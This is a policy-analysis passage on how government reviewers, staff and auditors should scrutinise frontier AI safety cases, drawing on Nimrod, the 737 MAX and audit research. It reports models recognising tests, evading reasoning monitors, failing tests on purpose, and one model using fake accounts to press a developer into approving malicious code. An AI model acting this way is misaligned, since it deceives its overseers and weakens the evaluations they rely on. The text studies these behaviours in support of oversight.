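Many safety cases depend on tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would be useful. These tests lose much of their value if the model can detect that it's being tested, because it may behave well only during tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the model, reports more signs than before that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being tested. It also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the first finding harder to interpret, because testers often look for awareness in a model's written reasoning. If the model can keep things out of that reasoning, it may have known it was being tested more often than testers could detect.

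Suppose a developer gives a model 200 simulated office tasks to see whether it deletes records to hide a mistake, and it never does. Suppose also that an untrustworthy model would do this in 2% of tasks when it didn't suspect a test. If an untrustworthy model never suspected a test, its chance of getting through all 200 tasks without a deletion would be 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so the clean result would be good evidence that the developer's model isn't of that kind.

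If the model recognises 180 of the tasks as tests and behaves well in all of them, only the other 20 can reveal bad behaviour. The chance of a clean result is then 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the untrustworthy model would usually pass. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour rises from 1.5% to 15%. These numbers are invented, and a real reviewer wouldn't know how many tests the model had recognised.

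OpenAI similarly cautioned in the system card for its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider this result together with the findings on test awareness. A developer that cites the lack of failures in a safety case but omits the caution gives the reviewer an obvious defeater, or reason to doubt the argument.

Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, since it may well misbehave elsewhere too. Success in a capability test is mostly still evidence of ability. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it can't break into Zero Energy without the ability to do so, unless it finds a way to cheat. Test awareness therefore most weakens arguments that a model is well behaved or too weak to be dangerous, which are arguments developers want to make.

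Experts can disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested weakens the evidence from an evaluation. During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that it was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A safety case could cite the improvement as its main evidence if it came from better training, but would have to discard much of that evidence if it came from test awareness.

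A reviewer can ask whether the model behaved differently in the runs where it showed signs of suspecting a test, and whether its behaviour changed when the developer made the tests more realistic. Realistic tests are hard to build. When AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment in 2026, the agent named the institute and worked out who one of the human operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

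### Nimrod and the record of poor review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire were decades old. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to find the flaws.

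He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards on its list open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the work as finished without revealing how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE's work. The ministry's team had delegated the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision.

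Only someone who knew the aircraft could have found the hot pipe, but anyone could have counted the unfinished entries. Reviewers therefore also need to know how organisations fail. A reviewer with that knowledge would have asked QinetiQ which reports it had read and, before the meeting, asked BAE how many hazards were still open. The same questions apply when an AI developer cites an outside assessment, because the assessor's name means little until the reviewer knows what the assessor examined.

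Faulty reasoning is another recurring problem. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports fallacies in three real safety arguments, including omitted evidence and unsupported conclusions. Three documents are too few to show how common such errors are, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is flawed. But safety professionals wrote these arguments for serious purposes, so reviewers shouldn't assume that an experienced author's logic is sound.

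### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the task itself causes part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read unclear evidence as favorable, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Her remedy was to make engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe, as hazard analysis traditionally does. Nimrod fits her account well, since its assessors began by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

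One reply to Leveson's objection is to build the search for problems into the safety case, as Assurance 2.0 does. That helps only if the people searching want to find problems, and a developer with a release date may not. Giving the job to an outsider who gains nothing from approval addresses the objection more directly.

A second reply is that a safety case written in the established way already starts with the hazards. Feakins and colleagues call cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety", and warn that AI developers could slip into producing them. They draw the same distinction in response to Greenblatt, a critic within AI safety, who argues that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues hold that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

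They want AI developers to adopt a sequence from safety engineering. The developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. It then records the remaining risk and names a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept it. A hazard log tracks each hazard and who must act on it.

In one example, the hazard is a model that gives out information useful for making biological or chemical weapons. The developer can't remove all such information from the training data because there is too much data. Instead, it uses human ratings of the model's answers to train the model to refuse, then adds another method to catch harmful requests that still get through. The ratings may also make the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users, and the risk owner has to accept that side effect explicitly. A reviewer can check each of these decisions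 more easily than if the developer presented only a final test score.

Feakins and colleagues also disagree with AI researchers about when a developer's culture and staff training matter. An earlier paper by Hilton and colleagues implied that arguments about these matter only for systems with low capabilities. Feakins and colleagues suggest that they matter more as systems become more capable and less transparent, because more then depends on the people who run them. The Nimrod case supports their view.

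Feakins and colleagues' answer to Leveson is incomplete, however. The Nimrod safety case had a list of hazards, but most of its entries were unfinished. Starting with hazards gives a reviewer something definite to check but doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. Their example argument also has placeholders where the test results would go, so it shows how to organise a case but provides no evidence that organising it this way catches more errors. They accept that many of the numerical methods used in older industries will probably not work well for frontier AI.

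Another proposal is for reviewers to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but it doesn't show that a second document would be useless. Asking one member of the review team to write two pages on why the developer is wrong would take little time, and would give the decision-maker a document that wasn't written to reassure them.

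### Whether training and checklists help

The best evidence on training reviewers comes from medical journals. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Reviewers were given three papers, one before any training and two afterwards, and the researchers had inserted nine major errors into each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 2.7 and 3.0 in the later two, and training made only a small difference.

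Those courses were short, and a medical paper is simpler than a safety case, so longer training in AI evaluation might do better. It is more worrying that, before the training, experienced reviewers working in their own field missed most of the serious errors.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with people who review safety cases, in any industry. Greenwell and his co-authors designed their list of fallacies to help reviewers, but even a well-designed list may not change what people notice. The same uncertainty applies to newer guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first advice for outside evaluators from a network of government AI institutes, completed in July 2026. It covers how to define a test's purpose, compare results fairly, draw out a model's abilities and keep usable logs. The advice is sensible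 and comes from people who do the work, but that doesn't show that evaluators who follow it make fewer mistakes.

An institute could test fairly cheaply whether a checklist helps reviewers find errors by copying the BMJ experiment. It could plant errors in a safety case, give the case to reviewers with and without a checklist, and count the errors each group finds. Until someone does this, governments should be cautious about treating a completed course or checklist as proof that a person can review a safety case. Asking the person to review a sample case with known errors would be a better test.

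### What a minister or senior official needs

A specialist reviewer must be able to read the raw records, repeat a calculation, rerun an important test or say exactly how someone else should, and explain which conclusions still hold if a flaw is found. A minister doesn't need these skills, but does need to understand what the decision would permit, what happens if the main claim is wrong, and whether an adviser has answered the question or avoided it.

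AISI reports that INESIA, France's AI evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by establishing what decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. Officials can apply the same idea when they question their advisers. The questions below need no technical training, but the follow-ups often matter more, because an adviser can prepare for the first question.

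| Question | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| What exactly would I be approving, and for how long? | What change to the system would bring it back to me? |
| If the main claim is wrong, who gets hurt and how badly? | How soon would we know, and who could stop it? |
| Which piece of evidence matters most? | Has anyone outside the company checked it, and what did they see? |
| Is this number typical, or the best result? | What were the test conditions, and which way does each one push it? |
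| What went wrong during testing? | If nothing did, who was looking? |
| Could the model have known this was a test? | What is left of the case without the tests it might have recognised? |
| Who on the review team disagrees? | Can I hear it from them? |
| What result would have changed your recommendation? | Did you write that down before you saw the results? |

Zero Energy shows what such questions can reveal. News reports highlighted a break-in that took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An official who asked whether that was typical would learn that it was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Constantin reports that the median was 15.4 hours and $168. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but Thesis9 points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one.

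An official who asked about the test conditions would learn of the setup mistake, the absence of a security team, and AISI's decision to switch off the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public service. The official would need enough background to distinguish a model from the product built on it, since the test measured what the model can do, not whether the product's safeguards would stop it. The model's abilities may be enough to justify warning hospitals and power companies, but an official deciding whether the public release is safe should ask to see the tests of the safeguards.

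## Finding the reviewers: government staff, secondees and outside auditors

A government can get the skills for a review by hiring specialists, borrowing them from other employers, using its own laboratories and security agencies, relying on private auditors, or placing examiners inside AI companies. Nobody has measured how well each works for AI, so the comparison below is based on how they operate and on experience in other industries.

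| Source of reviewers | Cost | Speed | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Full salaries, even between reviews | Months to hire, longer with security clearance | High, unless they hope to work for a developer | The best people leave, or managers overrule them |
| Secondees, on loan from another employer | Part or all of a salary for a fixed time | Weeks or months | Depends on who lends them | They go home and take their knowledge with them |
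| National laboratories and security agencies | Little new hiring, but other work suffers | Quick, because staff already have clearance | High towards developers | They reach secret conclusions that reviewers can't explain or use |
| Licensed private auditors | The developer usually pays | Quick once a licensing scheme exists | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | They go easy on a client to keep the contract |
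| Examiners inside a company | High, because each works on one company | Slow to negotiate, then quick | Tends to wear away | They come to see risks as the company does |

Most governments will need a mixture of permanent staff, secondees and outside auditors. Some permanent staff are essential, because someone in government has to notice when secondees or auditors have done poor work.

### Permanent staff

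The AI Security Institute (AISI) has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, and it has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying over how many years. If spread over three years, this would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

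Older figures for the other two bodies suggest that this is unusual. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that later became CAISI, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual funding. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Both bodies may have grown since.

Most of AISI's technical job offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, plus an employer's pension contribution of almost 29% of base salary. In 2025, Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has still brought top technical talent into government. The work is attractive partly because AISI's staff can work on several companies' models before release, which an employee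 of one developer can't do.

The government could afford to narrow the pay gap. Paying 100 specialists an extra £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year, about 15% of AISI's £66 million funding. The harder problem is political, because the best-paid specialists would earn well above the Prime Minister's salary, and officials elsewhere would ask why their own skills were worth less.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) already has some flexibility in how it hires. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI took its recruitment problem to the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, in 2024. The Commission recognised that AISI was competing for some of the most sought-after people in their fields. AISI can now hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but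 its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

Those rules let a foreign specialist work in government but don't guarantee access to every meeting. Jobs that need security clearance normally require about five years' residence in the UK. Slow and restrictive clearance can keep experts who lack a long history in the country from sharing their knowledge in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. In a review of cyber risk, the engineer who understands the model might then be unable to read the intelligence on likely attackers, leaving it to officials who don't understand the model. A team can detect this problem early by checking, for each important claim in the safety case, whether at least one person is both allowed to see all the evidence and able to judge it.

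Keeping people is a separate problem from hiring them. GovInsider also mentions frustration with rigid promotion structures, and AISI's total staff numbers don't show how long people stay. When a specialist leaves, the institute may lose the only person who remembers what a developer promised in its previous safety case.

In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the government can't manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills, and that the UK must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier. It attributed AISI's success so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wanted both protected and strengthened.

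The institute needs both long-serving staff and new recruits from developers. Someone who has spent eight years in government will know the history of every case but may never have trained a current-generation model. A new recruit from a developer will know current practice but may still own shares in that developer. The institute also needs to record which kind of reviewer reached each judgement.

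### Secondees and national laboratories

A secondee works for the government for a fixed period while keeping a job elsewhere. Secondments suit reviews that need a particular skill only briefly. For example, a university statistician could spend six weeks checking whether a developer's test results support its claimed failure rate, and AISI would not have to employ them for the rest of the year.

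Secondment creates a conflict of interest when the employer with the relevant expertise is an AI developer. An engineer on loan from one AI company would quickly spot weak tests in a rival's safety case, but would also learn the rival's secrets and might benefit if the rival's release were delayed. The conflict would be worse if the engineer reviewed the lending company's own safety case. Developers' staff can safely teach a review team how training and monitoring work in practice, but they shouldn't handle a particular company's case.

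Even an impartial secondee may leave before a review is finished. Suppose the statistician finds a flaw, the developer submits a corrected case four months later, and by then the statistician has gone back to teaching. The remaining staff know what the statistician concluded but can't tell whether the new tests show that the flaw is fixed. Pairing each secondee with a permanent colleague, who must be able to repeat the work before the secondee leaves, takes some time but prevents most such problems.

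The government already employs the reviewers it needs for some subjects. In February 2025 a minister told MPs that AISI would work with other parts of government, including the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among AISI's concerns. A weapons scientist can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a dangerous chemical or biological agent, and few private firms have a good reason to employ such scientists.

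Secrecy limits how much of this expertise can be shared. The scientist may be able to tell AISI that an answer is dangerous but not why, which leaves AISI unable to explain to the developer what to fix. Agencies also have their own interests. An agency that wants to use a model for hacking operations isn't a neutral judge of whether the model is too good at hacking. The review team should ask what the agency plans to do with the model, just as it would ask who is paying an outside auditor.

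### Lessons from nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the auditing in nine regimes, mostly American. They cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio devices, large online platforms, company accounts, financial securities, medical software, and cyber security at nuclear plants, in electricity grids and among government contractors. For each regime, the paper scores the industry's risks and records who designed the audits, collected the evidence, judged it and checked the auditors.

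Public bodies tended to do more where the possible harm was severe, the risks were uncertain, checking was intrusive and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few large companies dominated. In nuclear cyber security, for example, public bodies judge the evidence but share the work of collecting it with the operators' staff.

From these cases, Stein and colleagues drew a rule with three steps for deciding who should audit:

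1. Consider the industry. Severe and uncertain risks call for independent auditors, which favours public bodies.
2. Consider how much auditing it needs. A large market with many companies needs the flexible capacity of private firms, while a market with only a few companies can manage without it.
3. Consider the type of audit. The more intrusive the check and the more sensitive the information, the stronger the case for public auditors.

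Because frontier AI has few developers, uncertain risks and very sensitive information, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of models, particularly those in which evaluators can examine some or all of a model's internal workings. They think private auditors, under public oversight, may be more efficient at checking a company's governance and security, and at running "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

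Under this rule, a private firm could test the chatbot in the worked example by sending thousands of harmful requests through the public app. Government staff would take part in any test that required access to the model's internals. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body doing this work in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff.

They acknowledge that this estimate is rough, and the comparison it is based on is rough too. For instance, they measured public concern by counting news search results, and risk uncertainty partly by the length of technical standards. More importantly, they recorded who does the auditing in each industry but not whether it works. The pattern could mean that governments choose sensibly, or only that they take over after disasters. The recommendation for AI is still reasonable, because its main reasons, secrecy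 and the small number of developers, would hold without the other eight or nine industries. But a public auditor can have formal control of a regime without understanding what it approves.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Stein and colleagues found heavy public involvement in aircraft certification, among other regimes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

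In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal part of the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but didn't update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. Some FAA engineers learned of the higher figure only after the first crash.

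An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had passed on information about MCAS in fragments to groups that had little contact with each other. No FAA team had a clear view of what the whole system could do. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported on a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the FAA's own specialists on other safety questions.

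Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could have, so it made sense for the FAA to delegate work to them. Its mistake was to delegate judgement as well, and to keep too little expertise to notice when the design had changed. An AI developer could create the same problem by testing an agent that can read files, then releasing one that can also send emails and move money. If the only people who understand the difference work for the developer, the government depends on one of them to report it.

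Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that has the FAA approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and penalizes supervisors who interfere with them. AI regulators could copy those protections. They would help a worried engineer raise the alarm, but not much if the official who received the warning couldn't understand it or had a manager who preferred the company's view.

### Private auditors and who pays them

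In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a system centred on private auditors. Companies and non-profit organisations would use confidential information to check developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They argue that this would stop developers from "grading their own homework" without making the public rely entirely on governments for expertise and capacity.

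The auditors would look at the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Each finding would come with conditions and expire automatically when they no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much trust an audit deserves. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and take a broader view of its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the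 fourth could auditors rule out significant deception.

These levels would help a decision-maker see that a clean report at the first level shows only that the company's account is consistent, and that the account may still be incomplete. An auditor at that level could easily miss a gap like the one in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident.

The main weakness of private auditing is that the developer often chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of this from a trial with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors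 recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were far less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution audits are also easier to recheck, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, whereas two honest experts can disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. An auditor who goes easy on an AI developer would therefore be harder to catch, which makes independent appointment and payment more important.

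Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also urge developers and auditors to explore payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They propose an accreditation programme for audit firms and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US.

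The proposal's many contributors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and could gain from more demand for it. These staff know the practical difficulties better than most outsiders, but a government should get advice on the licensing rules from people who don't expect to need a licence.

Britain could build a similar market around AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help define what an auditor of AI in critical infrastructure must be able to do, and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, certify the firms that qualify. New firms could use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, instead of building their own. The government has also set up an £11 million fund for innovation in AI assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that their plan would take AISI beyond its present remit, and warn against overstretching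 its technical staff.

Shared software would make results easier to compare but could lead firms to make the same mistake. If five certified firms run the same tests in Inspect, a flaw in those tests could affect all five results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Certification should require each firm to design some of its own tests.

Companies also need auditors before any such system exists. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. With so little time, the auditors will probably come from a small group of existing organisations, and a government that wants its own specialists will compete with those organisations for staff.

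### Examiners inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside the developers. METR has placed staff at Anthropic, and OpenAI has named four organisations to assess it from within. The drawback is that a skilled person spends weeks or months on a single developer. However, an evaluator with access to the developer's offices and systems may be able to answer a question in an afternoon that would otherwise take a month of correspondence.

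Bank supervisors have used resident examiners for decades, and they know that examiners who rely on a company's staff for help every day can find it awkward to accuse them of anything. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision before the financial crisis and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. A government can reduce this risk by moving examiners between companies and by having colleagues who have never worked at the company review their conclusions. The government should be suspicious if an examiner's reports get steadily milder while the developer's models get more capable.

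Developers choose which evaluators to let in and can agree the terms with them. A government-appointed examiner would be more independent, but the government would need the developer's consent or a legal power to send one.

### Conflicts of interest

In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior job at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, the public agency that funds ambitious research. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described the new job as a global lobbying role.

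Onwurah asked how the government had protected confidence in ARIA's independence, and what assessment it had made before agreeing that Clifford could keep the chair. She also asked what would prevent him from accidentally or deliberately sharing commercially valuable information he obtained through ARIA, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (stepping out of particular decisions). She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

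ARIA doesn't review safety cases, so Clifford's position gave Anthropic no direct say over one. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI and ARIA work together on research into ways of verifying AI systems and tracing what AI agents do. If that happened, an Anthropic employee would chair an agency that was helping to decide how to check Anthropic.

Recusal works better for individual decisions, such as whether to fund a particular company, than for setting general priorities. Clifford could leave the room whenever Anthropic's name came up and still influence whether ARIA spent its money on verification or on something else. He also couldn't forget what he had learned about Anthropic's competitors. These problems can arise even when people act in good faith, so it's better to settle the limits before anyone takes a second job.

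The same questions apply to less senior staff. A reviewer may own a developer's shares, have a partner who works there or be hoping for a job offer. A strict rule, such as barring anyone who worked for a developer in the past two years, would exclude many of the people who best understand current models. A team could instead require recruits to sell their shares and bar them from reviewing their former employer's cases. Recruits might still be too hard on that employer's rivals, so the team should also record each reviewer's past employment beside their conclusions.

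Rules on leaving government matter as much. On 17 November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review of the rules on which outside jobs senior civil servants, diplomats and special advisers may take. Rules that concentrate on senior officials could miss the most important departure, because the person at AISI who knows most about the weaknesses in a developer's safeguards may be a mid-ranking engineer.

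The government can have a conflict of interest even when no individual does. The package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab has a different job from AISI's, but a minister deciding how to respond to a worrying safety case from either company would be dealing with a donor to one of the government's main AI projects.

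### Should AISI become the regulator?

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) told developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute to standards that the industry would develop with others. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, also wants AISI to remain non-regulatory, but ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI, wants to make it the regulator.

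Members of Parliament have suggested a third arrangement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights looked more broadly at AI and rights in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called for a new oversight body with real powers over the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

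The strongest reason not to turn AISI into a regulator is that developers would probably be less candid with it. An engineer may tell a research partner that a safeguard sometimes fails, but would probably consult a lawyer before telling a regulator who could fine the company. AISI could also lose staff, because many specialists who enjoy breaking into test networks would be less interested in drafting enforcement notices, and it can't easily outbid the private sector to replace them.

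Supporters of a regulatory AISI can reply that candour isn't worth much if nobody has to act on it. Goodwill can also disappear however AISI behaves. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI waited 17 days to regain access.

This disagreement lumps together two powers that Parliament could grant separately: a legal right to examine models and the power to stop their release. Giving AISI only the first would protect it from suddenly losing access, at least where British law could reach the company, and would leave penalties to someone else. Even that right might make developers less open, but no evidence yet shows how much.

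A separate regulator would solve the conflict between learning from developers and punishing them, but it would need its own experts. If it hired 40 good evaluators, many would probably come from AISI, which has little more than 100 technical staff. If it hired none, it couldn't question AISI's advice and would have to accept it, much as parts of the FAA accepted Boeing's account of MCAS. The danger is smaller with AISI because it isn't selling a product, but it still makes mistakes, as it did when it set up Zero Energy.

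On staffing grounds, the most practical version of the committee's proposal is a regulator with a small technical team that can commission tests from AISI and challenge the results. The team would need the expertise to reject a safety case that AISI had found acceptable, and Parliament would have to make the regulator independent enough to do so. Making AISI the regulator would require fewer specialists, and becomes more attractive if the government can't recruit a second team.

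## What to ask the developer for

The reviewer of the chatbot case asked for configuration records and new tests only after finding gaps in the argument. A government that expects to read many safety cases can ask for most of this material before the developer decides what to include.

To write the list, the reviewer works out what would make each claim false, which records would show that, and what later change would put the answer out of date. The wording of a request strongly affects what it reveals. Asking OpenAI in June to describe its monitoring might not have revealed the runs it missed. A better request would have been for a list of every run in which a model used tools, with a column showing whether the monitor was on, because someone at OpenAI would have had to look for unmonitored runs to fill it in.

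### What to report, and to whom

The broadest list comes from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They sort what a developer should report into three groups:

- **Development and deployment:** current and upcoming training runs, including the data, computing power and training objectives, and what people use the model for.
- **Risks and harms:** results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses.
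- **Mitigations:** safeguards, monitoring, security and internal review, including occasions when these procedures failed or the company didn't adopt them.

The failed procedures are easy to leave off a request, and a company's policy documents are unlikely to mention them.

Under the proposal, governments would receive all the information. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information on risks and mitigations, to protect commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. A developer would have to contribute its own information before it could see anyone else's. Kolt and colleagues admit that these kinds of information overlap. For example, a new method of making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and a capability that competitors would like to copy.

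They say a government recipient needs to be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. They also suggest that specialist agencies might receive the reports in their own fields, so a cybersecurity agency would get those on hacking. This would make good use of the agencies' expertise, but it could repeat the problem with the 737 MAX, where no team at the regulator saw the whole system. One team should therefore keep a list of everything the developer has sent and who has it.

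### Before and during training

In 2023, three leading AI companies promised the UK government early access to their models. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023), Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that this would give officials enough warning. They proposed a voluntary pilot in which companies would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, then the government's AI policy unit. The first report would ideally arrive at least a month before training began. Fuller versions would follow during training, at least a month before release, and after release.

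Each report would cover the model's capabilities and the computing used to train it, including the number and type of chips, the training time and the location. Mulani and Whittlestone also wanted a full account of the tests the company had run, which makes it harder to report only the convenient ones. Suppose a model can break into a practice network in half its attempts. If the developer runs five attempts, there is a 97% chance that at least one fails. Reporting only that failure would be accurate, but it would mislead the reader about what the model can do.

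Early requests have become more important since then, because companies now make major safety decisions long before release. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. A government that first heard about the model shortly before release could not influence that decision.

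Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, likens waiting until deployment to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Asking the developer for better records doesn't solve this second problem, but it can show a reviewer which claims rest on tests and which rest on somebody's judgement.

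OpenAI's September guidelines for training safety cases, which 卜 describes in detail, are a good source of specific requests in three technical areas. In alignment training, which shapes how the model behaves, staff and automated tools check the training data and look for tasks on which the model could score well by cheating. In containment, the company strengthens the closed environment where the model works, repeatedly attacks that environment to find weaknesses, and stores records of what its AI agents do in a form nobody can alter. In monitoring, the company tries to catch as much known misbehaviour as it can, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

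The guidelines also call for a "dissent report", in which someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in the case and separately assesses the risk. The training team has to respond to the report, and the case then goes to the senior leaders who can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

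A reviewer should ask for the dissent report, the training team's response and each leader's decision, because these documents show what worried the people who knew the system best. For the automatic pause, a reviewer can ask for every alert, along with when it appeared and when somebody acknowledged it. A record with no pauses could mean that staff always responded quickly or that the pause never worked, so the reviewer should also ask for a drill in which staff deliberately leave an alert unanswered.

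After a serious incident, OpenAI also wants to be able to trace everything a misbehaving model contributed to, such as training data it wrote or other models' work it graded. The results of that trace are worth requesting even when the incident seems to be over, since the next model may have learned from the bad data. OpenAI plans to publish its findings once an investigation ends, but a government deciding whether the next model is safe can't wait that long and should ask for early notice and interim findings.

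On 12 October, two weeks after OpenAI published its guidelines, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the technical practices it considered most urgent for frontier developers. Much like OpenAI, it concluded that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. OpenAI's guidelines describe how it intends to check its own work, whereas AISI wants developers and others to agree on practices that could later inform formal standards. Agreed practices would make it easier for reviewers to write requests and compare answers. At present, one company might count every blocked action as an incident while another counts only escapes, and the more careful company would look worse.

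### During use inside the company

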